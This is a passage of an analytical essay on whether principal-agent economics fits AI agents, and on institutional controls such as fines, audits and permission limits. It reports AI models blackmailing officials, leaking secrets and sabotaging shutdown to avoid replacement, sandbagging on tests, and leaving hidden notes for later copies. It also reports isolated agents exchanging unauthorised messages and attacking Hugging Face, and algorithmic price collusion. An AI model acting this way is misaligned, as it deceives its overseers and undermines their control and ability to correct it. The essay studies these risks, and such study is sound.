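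An inspector can catch an auditor who invents his readings, but would find nothing wrong with the temperature log. The log is also part of the clerk's and the manager's work, so they have some reason to defend it. If the roads are still bad, the council may well add another form. Bromley and Powell expected such procedures to make organisations more complicated, divert resources from their main work and lead to constant reform. The Gujarat reform could also become a procedure that people follow correctly without achieving its purpose. An auditor might measure accurately on a day when the factory, knowing he was coming, had switched on equipment that it left off for the rest of the year.

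Some procedures were useless from the start. Moe argued that an agency's opponents sometimes ask for cumbersome rules, and those rules may be working exactly as the opponents intended. Other useless procedures may do too little harm to be worth removing, in which case an economist would be right to count them as part of the residual loss.

### What would count against the institutional claim

The Gujarat auditors began reporting more pollution in the first season of the reform, after 13 years of the old system. Habit seems to have had little effect on them once their pay and supervision changed. This favours the economists' account of why auditors falsified reports. Mitnick's theory is more useful for explaining why nobody changed the arrangement sooner, even though most people involved knew it did not work.

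That part of the theory would be hard to defend if institutions usually adopted such reforms soon after learning that the benefits exceeded the costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits in Gujarat at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but the regulator did not bear all the costs or receive all the benefits. It was also an unusually willing partner. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the regulator approved the changes under study and took part in the research team. A better test would follow regulators that had not volunteered and check whether those with more staff or income depending on a bad audit system kept it longer. If they did not, the idea that institutions come to depend on deviation would lose most of its support.

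Historians could make a similar comparison among the chartered trading companies. All the European companies in Asia had employees who traded privately, and the Hudson's Bay and Royal African companies also struggled to control distant agents. If the companies that allowed private trade were no more likely to change their purpose than those that suppressed it, the East India Company's turn from trade to government would need another explanation.

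## Do principal-agent models fit AI agents?

The East India Company could make a merchant rich by letting him trade for himself, and could ruin him by dismissing him. An AI agent has no property or career, so it is hard to see what a principal could offer it or threaten it with. AI agents still do things their principals do not want, and since 2019 economists and AI researchers have argued about whether agency theory can predict how much harm this will cause.

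### An argument about catastrophe

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how AI could lead to disaster without any one system suddenly seizing power. He observed that it is easier to build a system that persuades Bob to vote for Alice than one that helps Bob decide whether he should. A system can learn persuasion by trial and error, but nobody can quickly measure whether a vote was wise. Christiano expected better AI to pursue measurable proxies for what people want until the proxies no longer matched the real goals. Law enforcement, for example, might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. He also feared that some systems would come to seek influence, game the tests people set, and spread until people could not regain control.

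The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a claim about agency that research on the subject did not support. He thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in line with activity. If AI agents do twice as much, their principals should gain about twice as much and lose about twice as much to deviation, which still leaves them better off. Christiano seemed to be predicting that losses would outgrow gains. Economists' models typically produce modest losses, even though they usually assume "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents". Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch looking for people to run the kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better with more capable agents.

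Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered Hanson in 2020, after consulting Christiano and several economists. Christiano told them that he expected AI agents to earn ordinary agency rents and to do most of the damage later, when they used what they had gained. Similarly, an employee might buy a gun with her wages and shoot her employer, but a model of how hard she works would not include that harm. Agency theory could therefore be right about the size of rents without covering the harm Christiano fears.

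Carlier and Davidson also considered an older worry, that an AI system might cause a disaster by doing something its designers had never thought of. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine asked to stop the oceans becoming more acidic invents a fast-acting catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most agency models exclude this kind of accident because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions, but the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two.

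Hanson objected that critics can dismiss any theory by pointing out that its assumptions are unproven, and that ordinary employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do. He argued that if models without unawareness had left a large share of real agency problems unexplained, economists would have had strong reason to publish models that included it. In his view, people who believe AI is different should produce such models themselves. He did not mind that the models' conclusions might follow directly from the assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand.

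Wells Fargo's fake accounts suggest that each side is partly right. The bank apparently failed to foresee what its bonuses would lead managers to do, so a principal's unawareness of what agents might do is an ordinary problem, as Hanson said. But the standard models leave this problem out, so the modest losses they predict are poor evidence about agents whose options nobody can list. The models also assume that both principals and agents are infinitely clever, so they don't cover agents who are smarter than their principals.

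The child monarch is a better comparison because the child is less capable than the agents. However, courts, rival nobles and other adults can stop a regent. Where those restraints have failed, guards have killed the rulers they were supposed to protect. The outcome therefore depends as much on the institutions around the child as on the regent's ability.

History partly supports Hanson against the gradual part of Christiano's story. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, points out that since the industrial revolution people have pursued more proxies, and pursued them harder, while life has generally improved. But people also noticed many of the bad proxies and replaced them, and Christiano fears they will lose the ability to do so.

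### Does hidden work guarantee a rent?

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that AI agents would inevitably earn some agency rents, because their interests would differ from their principals' and nobody could monitor them perfectly. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned this, citing a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent earns no rent, even though the principal cannot see the agent's effort. He also expected competition between agents to eliminate any rent. Carlier and Davidson weakened their claim, but still thought competition would rarely be strong enough to remove rents entirely.

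Wei Dai was right that imperfect monitoring alone does not give the agent a rent. In the model of effort and risk, the council cannot see how carefully the crew packs each hole, but it can lower the fixed fee until the job is barely worth taking. The crew earns a rent when something prevents this, such as having no savings to pay for failure.

In that case, competition may not help. The crew without savings needed a bonus of 10 to take care. Suppose a rival offers to work for a bonus of 8. The rival would then gain 3.4 from careful work and 4 from careless work, so it would be careless. A council that understood this would refuse the offer.

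An AI agent has no savings either, and it would grow rich only if it could keep what it earned and use it later. Hanson compared AI systems with slaves, whose owners took most of their earnings above subsistence, and expected the owners of AI to do the same. Some AI systems also stop running when a task ends, so they have little chance to save. Christiano's route for AI agents to gain influence therefore depends on whether they can hold money, computing power or access to other systems over time, which closer monitoring of their work would not determine.

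### Rewards with gaps in them

Designers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this rule to an incomplete contract, an idea from economics. A designer can't list every situation the system will meet, just as a council can't list everything its road crew will find.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took from legal scholars the point that human contracts work partly because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. The foreman at the collapsed culvert can rely on such terms, but a robot that scores one point for each hole would score the same for a hole there as for one anywhere else. They wanted researchers to build AI that could, like the foreman, use custom to fill in what an instruction leaves out.

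Principal-agent models fit AI agents less well where economists assume that the two sides will bargain over a gap in the contract when it arises. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the council and the crew could negotiate over the roller. A trained system may instead act on the score it learned from. Russell, whom Kolt quotes, observes that when designers leave out something they care about, the system will often push it to an extreme. The crew that earned a bonus for each hole did this with packing, which it skipped entirely to spend the whole day filling.

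Recent AI agents take instructions in ordinary language, but those instructions still leave gaps. Kolt's main example is a test that the technologist Mustafa Suleyman proposed, in which someone tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which website to use, which customers to approach, or what the agent may tell them. Kolt suggests training agents to be unsure of their principals' goals, so that they ask questions more often. But each question takes some of the time the principal hoped to save, and an agent can ask only about the gaps it notices.

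Unlike a robot that counts holes, language models have trained on economics textbooks and many accounts of human customs and behavior, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*. But a system can describe a custom correctly and still act against it, so this knowledge does not by itself fill the gaps in its instructions.

### Familiar problems and weaker remedies

Kolt thinks agency theory describes the problems of AI agents well. Users cannot easily tell what an agent can do or whether it did its work properly. They have to leave it some discretion, and it may pass tasks to other agents they know nothing about. But Kolt has doubts about the theory's remedies.

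The first difficulty in applying principal-agent models to AI agents is incentives. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money", and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. A developer could perhaps build an agent that cared about its own wealth and then pay it, but this would create a new conflict of interest, which agency law tries to prevent.

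Monitoring is also harder, because AI agents may work faster than people can follow and in far greater numbers. Kolt quotes three legal scholars who point out that it is circular to ask people to supervise systems that are supposed to outperform them. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they have the same kinds of faults, and people might trust the agents more because they were being monitored.

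Enforcement usually relies on dismissal, fines, prison or disgrace. An AI agent may not respond to the last three. Its principal can dismiss it by switching it off, but this may be expensive if a business has come to depend on it, and some agents might resist being switched off. An agent that valued its freedom would be easier to threaten but also have more reason to resist.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about the economists' remedies. They focus mainly on systems in which a supervising AI agent divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. The supervisor cannot see everything the others do. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the supervisor would soon run out of room if it tried to read all their work. It also cannot interpret their internal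 calculations, and they may not show it their reasoning. Rauba and colleagues argue that if the agents' goals also differ from the supervisor's, the system has both defining features of a principal-agent problem.

Rauba and colleagues apply principal-agent models to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its principal does not share. AI researchers use "covert subversion" to describe a system that acts against its principal while hiding what it does. Rauba and colleagues see this as ordinary moral hazard. In "deferred subversion", a system behaves well to gain trust and misuses that trust later. They class this as adverse selection, the economists' term for trouble that arises because one side hides relevant facts before a deal, as when a seller hides a used car's faults.

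It is unclear what counts as a contract with an AI system. One suggestion is that its release to the public is the nearest equivalent, which works well enough for distinguishing hidden actions from hidden characteristics. But in the used-car model, buyers who fear faulty cars offer low prices, so the owners of good cars stop selling. A trustworthy AI system does not withdraw from service because the price is too low, though its developer might. The economic terms therefore fit AI systems better than the predictions do, at least until someone specifies who chooses whether to take part in the market.

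### What would an AI agent work for?

Rauba and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a gold mine. A large find brings the owner 2,000 and a small one 500. Hard work raises the chance of a large find from one third to two thirds. Without a bonus, the miner shirks and the owner expects to make 1,000. A bonus of 100 for a large find is enough to make the miner work hard, and the owner then expects to make about 1,433.

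Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents are more like the agents in economic models than people are, because developers explicitly train them to maximise something. But reward in training works differently from pay. A miner's wage or bonus gives the miner a reason to do the job today and leaves their character much as it was. Training is more like schooling, because reward changes the system's internal settings so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, and the system usually keeps acting that way after the reward stops.

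Carlier and Davidson suggested that computing power could replace the wage in economic models, since AI systems need it to run. This substitution would be useful only if a system reliably acted to get more computing power. The evidence on whether AI systems have stable preferences is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite two 2025 studies. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models chose much as textbook economic agents do, while Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenged the idea that the models' preferences are stable.

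The lack of a wage could be an advantage. Most people dislike work beyond a certain point, but developers can in principle build an agent that does not. Hadfield and Koh suggest that this could prevent shirking and remove the need to monitor or enforce effort. An agent that did not mind risk would also help, because the principal would not have to compensate it for bearing risk.

This would end only one kind of slack. A tireless agent can still work on the wrong thing, and Hadfield and Koh themselves say that we cannot be sure what AI agents are optimising. Researchers have also studied sandbagging, in which AI systems deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Sandbagging resembles shirking, but it isn't caused by tiredness, and an agent that enjoyed its work might still do it.

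### Motive, competence or misread instructions

Kolt argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. When a chief executive harms the shareholders, the cause is usually disloyalty, but an AI agent may simply be unable to do what the user asked. A customer service agent might misstate a company's policy because it has never encountered a similar question. Incentives would not correct that error, just as a bonus for durable repairs would not help a crew that cannot lay asphalt.

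In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents based on either model overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 varied its behaviour more with what each side knew, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values it had acquired in training. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but they suggest that agents can deviate for a reason other than incompetence, one that the usual two-party model leaves out. A user's agent already has habits from its developer's training, so what looks to the user like disloyalty may be obedience to the developer, who is also a principal.

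Kolt raises a similar concern about present-day companies, which might let an AI agent use a customer's confidential information for marketing. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The AI agent need not gain anything from it, as the benefit goes to the developer.

In 2025 researchers began to report more dramatic conflicts. Lynch and colleagues, whose work Rauba and colleagues use as evidence, put language models in simulated companies where the model faced replacement or had a goal that clashed with the company's. Models from every developer they tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Hadfield and Koh mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. In safety tests, Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of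 itself when it expected its memory to be wiped.

A system that writes a workable blackmail letter does not lack skill, but it is harder to tell whether its own motives or its instructions led it to write one. Someone who gives a system a goal and then threatens to replace it has arguably given it a reason to prevent the replacement, even if it has no wish to survive. A model's written reasoning cannot settle the question, because it does not always match what produced the behaviour. The researchers also designed these situations so that misconduct was the only way to achieve the goal. The experiments therefore show that such misconduct is possible when goals conflict, but not how often conflicts that sharp arise in ordinary work.

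Some failures fit none of the three explanations. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then began giving bad advice on unrelated subjects, and suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. It could evidently write good code, nobody had told it to recommend murder, and it had nothing to gain. A narrow change in training had altered its behaviour broadly. This has no clear counterpart in a theory where the agent's preferences stay the same while its contract changes.

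The behavior of pricing software can look deliberate when it may be partly a mistake. In laboratory studies and in real markets, separate pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh report one explanation, which is that the algorithms stop trying some strategies too early and so never learn that undercutting a rival would be profitable. Customers pay the higher prices either way, but a regulator who looked for an agreement might not find one.

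Hanson's article listed easy coordination among agents as one of the conditions that make agency harder. A principal with many agents can normally compare them or ask them to report on one another, but these methods work badly once the agents cooperate. Kolt sees a similar risk when an AI agent creates others to help it, since the helpers might collude.

### Does more capability mean more loss?

The inspection model shows when losses would grow in line with activity, as Hanson expected. Suppose a new agent does four times as much work as the old one, so the stake rises from 100 to 400. Whether losses also rise fourfold depends on how much harder the work is to check.

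| Situation | Stake | Price of an hour of inspection | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 100 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| New agent, no harder to check | 400 | 4 | 40 | 76 |
| New agent, 4 times as hard to check | 400 | 16 | 80 | 144 |
| New agent, 16 times as hard to check | 400 | 64 | 160 | 256 |

Costs rise in proportion to activity only in the third row. They rise more slowly if checking gets no harder, and faster if it gets much harder. Hanson's conclusion still holds up well. If the old agent's work was worth 200 and the new agent's is worth 800, the principal keeps 164 with the old agent and, even in the worst row, 544 with the new one.

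Checking AI agents' work may be getting harder. When Rauba and colleagues wrote, language models could complete tasks that take people about five hours, up from about 30 minutes a year earlier. Longer tasks usually take longer to check, and a principal who needs a day to verify a day's work has saved little by delegating it. But some of the work AI agents do is much faster to check than to do, like solving a crossword.

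The table still assumes that the principal knows the stake. At worst, the council could stop inspecting and lose 400, and it would know this before hiring anyone. A more capable agent may also find actions that the principal did not include in its calculation.

Suppose the council asks an AI agent to reduce complaints about potholes, and the agent always chooses the option that reduces them most.

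| Best option the agent can find | Fall in complaints | Benefit to road users |
|---|---|---|
| Send the crew to holes in the order that people report them | 10 | 10 |
| Plan the crew's route so that it repairs twice as many | 20 | 20 |
| Make the complaint form so long that most people give up | 50 | −5 |

The first improvement in the agent's ability doubles the benefit to road users, but the next leaves them worse off than if the council had never used the agent. A council that had seen only the first improvement would have had good reason to expect the next to help too. If the council had forbidden the agent to change the form, the agent would have stayed with the better routes, at least until it found another way to discourage complaints.

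This can happen in practice. Kolt quotes a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which found that more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on a flawed measure but lower on the true goal. The experiments began with flawed measures, so they cannot show how often developers make such mistakes or how quickly they correct them. But they contradict the idea that greater ability is harmless if everything else stays the same. Hanson seems right about agents whose options the principal understands, but his critics have the better case when the agent can find options the principal has missed.

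### What carries over

Principal-agent theory applies least well to AI agents where it depends on human preferences. Economists explain much of the residual loss by human agents' dislike of effort and risk, and by the need to pay them enough to keep them from working elsewhere. An AI agent may not dislike effort or risk, and may have no other job to take. Its developer still has expenses and can choose its customers, so ordinary contract economics applies to the developer.

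Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning that agents rewarded on a measure will neglect unmeasured work applies to AI agents almost unchanged, because it requires only that the agent respond to the measure. Their remedy is harder to copy. A council can stop paying a road crew for each hole it fills and rely on the crew's goodwill, but a developer who trains a system by reward has to score something. The developer can instead train the system to imitate people, which avoids a score but copies human faults along with human judgement.

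Limits on what an agent may do are also useful whatever its motives. The council capped how many loads of asphalt its official could buy, and the cap would work equally well on an AI system that bought too much because of a faulty forecast. However, economists who study such limits assume that the agent cannot get round them, so, as Carlier and Davidson point out, their research cannot show whether anyone could confine an AI system in practice.

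Principals may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences, which would give them more power than the theory normally assumes. In Rogoff's model, the government has to find a central banker who already dislikes inflation. Hadfield and Koh describe how someone could give an AI negotiator whatever preferences would win the best deal, such as a reluctance to agree. This can backfire if both sides do it. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100 and the seller would part with it for 60. If the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 70 and the seller's refuses to take less than 90, they make no deal and lose the 40 they could have shared.

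Comparing agents with one another, as the informativeness principle recommends, is less reliable when many of them are copies. If 1,000 shoppers each misjudge a product's value by about 10, independently and in either direction, their average will typically be wrong by about 0.3. If they all use the same AI agent and it overvalues the product by 10, the average will be wrong by 10. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want. Similarly, a council that compared its roads with those of neighbouring towns would miss any fault the copies shared if every town used the same system.

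## Can institutions contain AI agents that incentives do not reach?

A council that doesn't know its AI agent's goals cannot design a bonus for it, but it can still require a clerk to sign off any payment over £500. This check works the same way whether the agent is mistaken, disloyal or obeying its developer.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue for institutions on the grounds that training alone cannot guarantee good conduct. They infer this from experiments in which models behaved well under test and pursued other aims elsewhere. They also observe that agents that behave well separately may do harm together. Testing every pair would take 4,950 tests for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. An institution's designers could instead check its rules once and then monitor each agent, so the work would grow only in proportion to the number of agents.

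That saving is probably smaller than it looks. Twenty firms that fix prices together may gain more than two firms would, so a fine that deters two may be too small to deter twenty, and somebody would have to check the rules again. But checking a public list of penalties is still much easier than reading the goals of 1,000 models.

### Rules with an "or else"

The proposal borrows a grammar of rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a complete rule specifies who must do what, when, and what happens if they don't. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt usually lacks that consequence. Pierucci and colleagues would add it by publishing a file that lists every offence and its penalty. A program called the Oracle checks public records for offences, and another called the Controller applies the listed penalty and logs it. Penalties rise from a warning to a fine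 to suspension, and an offender can return to good standing by behaving well.

The penalties are meant to make misconduct unprofitable. If Δ*π* is what an agent gains from misconduct, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its size, the penalty deters when

*p*·*S* ≥ Δ*π*.

By the same reasoning, an East India Company merchant with a lucrative post would refuse a bribe. The reasoning does not require the AI agent to have a conscience, which Pierucci and colleagues regard as a strength because AI systems may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that help keep people honest.

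### An experiment with two firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same short title, tested the idea in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices and quantities and kept notes between rounds.

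An earlier version of this market, by Lin and colleagues, shows what the firms can gain by colluding. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output of that product. One firm makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

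If each firm instead makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it produces 60, the price rises to 70 and it earns 1,800. Either firm could earn another 200 for one round by entering the other's market, so the arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate. Lin and colleagues found that language models settled into this kind of market division without being told to.

In this example, collusion is worth about 356 a round to each firm. The first fine in the experiment was 35 per cent of a round's profit, or 630 here. A fine of that size deters collusion only if the chance of being fined is above 56 per cent. Repeat offenders could lose the whole round's profit, and then a chance of about 20 per cent is enough to deter them.

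Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three commercial models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them among today's strongest. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 times with no rules, 15 times with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 15 times under the public rules and penalties. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing how much firms specialised, and how much one firm dominated each product, with what independent competition would produce. The complete division in the example would score 4, or "severe".

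| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties reduced the score in all six pairings. The ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it than without it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to govern agents by writing good instructions.

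However, the agents did not behave well from the start. The Controller took some action in 81 of the 90 runs with penalties and issued 427 fines. On average, the first sanction took effect at about the fifth round. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from agents learning after a warning or fine. That is acceptable for prices, but it would help little if the first offence were a disaster.

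The prompt also told every agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, which fines reduce. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalties can restrain agents whose goal is money, but it cannot show that they restrain agents with other goals. It also had no group that received the regular notices about its conduct without the fines. Those notices advised firms to diversify, so some of the effect may have come from the advice.

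Another difficulty, similar to the policing paradox, is that the researchers scored the result using the same two signs the Oracle watched for, specialisation and dominance. Suppose that both firms in the example make 30 of each product. Neither specialises or dominates, so they would score 0. Yet the price would still be 70, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than it would by competing. Customers would be no better off than under complete division. The Oracle also tested for firms whose quantities stayed too similar, which might have caught this, but the final score would not.

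Lower profits suggest that the firms competed harder, though fines account for some of the fall. The main results do not include the prices customers paid, which would be better evidence of competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and they want tests with more firms and agents that can communicate.

### What a penalty needs

Pierucci and colleagues claim that good enough penalties make compliance the best choice regardless of an agent's internal preferences. But their model subtracts the penalty from the agent's payoff, which assumes that the agent minds it. Suppose an agent cares about a pound of its firm's profit only *v* times as much as the model assumes, and gains *G* from misconduct for some other reason. The condition becomes

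*p*·*v*·*S* ≥ *G*.

If *v* is one tenth, the fine has to be ten times as large, and no fine is large enough if *v* is zero. Suspension may deter an agent that aims only to finish its task, but it will not deter one that expects to finish before anyone suspends it.

A penalty also has to follow the offender. The Maghribi traders could shun a cheat because he could not return under a new identity. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent, which weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce. Suspending an agent for a month might cost its owner 500 in lost work, but an owner who can start an identical agent under a new name for 5 loses only 5.

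Törnberg would therefore make an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent, with records of what the agent did and which model it used. This seems the best solution to the problem of identity. It also directs the fine at the owner, who can respond to incentives even if the agent cannot, and so gives the owner a reason to choose and supervise agents carefully.

Finally, institutions must be able to detect violations. When OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had already found a way to exchange messages without their designers' authorisation. An Oracle that reads only public records would miss such messages, just as the auditors in Indonesia missed the jobs that went to officials' relatives.

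Even honest checking can hide how often an agent makes mistakes, which Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls "masking". Suppose that an agent gets 67 of every 100 decisions right and a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of its mistakes. The council receives about 90 good decisions. If it judges the agent by that figure, it may decide that it doesn't need the reviewer, and the number of good decisions will then fall to 67. The council should keep a separate record of the agent's accuracy before review.

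Azevedo also calculates how much review a weak agent needs. If an agent is right 55 per cent of the time, and the reviewer catches 65 per cent of the mistakes in the work she reads, she has to read about 85 per cent of it to raise overall accuracy to 80 per cent, so delegation would save little. These results come from theory and simulations by one independent researcher, and assume that the reviewer's skill stays constant, though real reviewers tire.

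### Institutions inside and around the agent

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building the institution into the AI system itself. Five parts, which handle exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for computing resources. If the system made up a convenient answer, the knowledge part would detect the conflict with its stored facts, and the parts responsible would lose resources. Over time, inventing answers should leave those parts with fewer resources than working them out would.

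This mechanism requires the parts to adjust to losing resources, much as a model adjusts to reward in training. Unlike a fine, it doesn't require the system to want money. It still depends on detection, since the knowledge part cannot penalise a falsehood that agrees with its own mistaken records. Chai concedes that the parts might settle on bland answers that avoid penalties but help nobody. He aims to penalise misconduct and make it detectable and correctable, and he expects people to supervise such systems permanently. The paper reports no test of whether the design makes a system safer.

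Törnberg is more interested in what agents do together. He proposes seven principles for science done by AI agents, drawn largely from research on shared resources and on how groups acquire knowledge. For example, an agent's owner would earn credits when the agent reviews other agents' papers, and would spend those credits to submit the agent's own papers. This scheme relies on an incentive, and Törnberg warns that it may lead agents to write shallow reviews or praise one another's work.

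Törnberg's principle of independence does not depend on motives. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, three reviews are no better than one. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different owners and, where possible, different families of models, and record every judgement before any reviewer sees another's.

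He runs a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, on several of these principles, so he has some stake in them. But he presents them as hypotheses and proposes to test them by placing matched groups of agents under different rules. Researchers can rarely do this with human institutions, whose members and histories differ. Such experiments would be a better basis for choosing rules than analogies with fisheries or scientific journals.

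*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers chains in which one agent passes work to another. It proposes delegating a task only when somebody can check the result, and splitting a task that is too hard to check until each piece can be checked. Agents would be matched to tasks through competitive bids and contracts with automatic penalties, which rely on incentives. The paper also proposes giving each agent a defined role and controlling irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, more strictly than reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

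They also worry that long chains of agents weaken judgement. If each agent carries out any request that does not break an explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the start may pass through every later agent unchallenged. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and ask about them before continuing. That safeguard relies on the agent's own judgement, so it would not restrain an agent that preferred to carry on.

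| Proposal | What depends on agents responding to rewards or costs | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pierucci and colleagues | Fines, and credits for good conduct | Suspension, and limits on what an offender can do |
| Chai | Competition between parts for computing resources | Human monitoring and redesign |
| Törnberg | Credits for reviewing, though these go to owners | Independent reviewers, public records and correction |
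| Tomašev and colleagues | Competitive bids and automatic penalties | Checks on results, defined roles and strict control of irreversible tasks |

Most of the new measures in these proposals are in the second column, and most of the measures that would work on an agent with unknown goals are in the third. Suspension belongs in the third column because, although the threat of it deters only an agent that wants to keep working, suspending an agent stops it whatever its goals, unless it can get around the suspension.

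### Controls that do not depend on the agent's motives

A permission limit has to be complete and secure. An agent that cannot pay more than £500 at a time can still make 100 payments of £500, so the council also needs to limit the daily total. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That isolation did not depend on fines or bonuses, but it was not secure enough.

Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. If the council's bank holds each payment for two days, the clerk can cancel a wrong one. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments, and some actions have no waiting period. The council can put back a road sign after taking it down, but it cannot recall a confidential file that its agent has published.

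Insurance compensates people after an AI agent harms them, whether the agent was malicious or mistaken. Liability makes the developer pay. Neither requires anything of the agent, though both work partly by changing the incentives of the people who build it.

Liability is weakest when the harm is greater than the developer's wealth. Suppose a system has one chance in 100 of doing harm worth 1,000, and a precaution costing 4 would remove the risk. The precaution is worth its cost because it prevents an average loss of 10. But a developer with assets of only 100 can lose no more than 100, so the precaution saves the developer only 1 on average, too little to justify paying 4. The road crew without savings presented the same problem. Compulsory insurance for the full 1,000 would help if the insurer could see whether the developer had taken the precaution and charged 10 more if it had not. But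 an insurer could hardly cover a harm large enough to ruin the insurer as well.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

Several measures of 2026 fit Mitnick's idea of buffering. OpenAI limits the full hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, which reduces the number of people who could misuse them without changing what the model can do. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company also paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause prevents new harm from training while it lasts, but any lasting benefit depends on what the developer fixes during it.

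Other measures add monitoring. In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. Illinois legislators have taken up audits in SB 315, and California legislators have taken up a register of auditors in AB 1405.

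Anthropic's policy change in February is harder to classify. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones, but critics could object that the promise now lapses when competition is closest and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

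This looks more like adaptation than distortion in Mitnick's sense. Anthropic adjusted its rule to what its rivals were doing, and its own models' misconduct does not seem to have been the cause. It also still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. A sign of distortion would be developers coming to rely on income from systems they knew to be unsafe and weakening their rules to protect that income. A single policy change cannot establish this, but a series of such changes, each following a commercial success, would be good evidence.

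### Who chooses the auditor

Outside evaluators and auditors are useful only if they can report bad news without losing income. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more pollution once factories no longer chose and paid them. An AI developer that chooses, pays and can dismiss its own evaluators has the same power over them that the factories had over their auditors. Suppose an audit firm earns 100 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report that ends the contract would cost the firm 500. If a public body had assigned the firm and paid it from a common fund, the firm would lose nothing by making the same report.

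A register of auditors can keep out firms that lack the skill or have a record of false reports, but it does not by itself determine who hires them. Under a voluntary accord the developer can also end the arrangement, so an auditor has to consider whether a damaging report will lose it the work. The Gujarat remedy would be to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee and have someone else repeat some of their tests.

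This would be harder for AI. A pollution engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney, but few people may be able to test an advanced model, and many of them may have worked for its developer or hope to. Auditors may also use AI systems, and if those systems come from the developer under audit, auditor and developer may overlook the same faults. An auditor that finds a serious fault also needs someone with the power to act on it. In the Indian nurses' scheme, for example, the records remained accurate long after supervisors had stopped enforcing the penalties.

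### When tolerating deviation is a mistake

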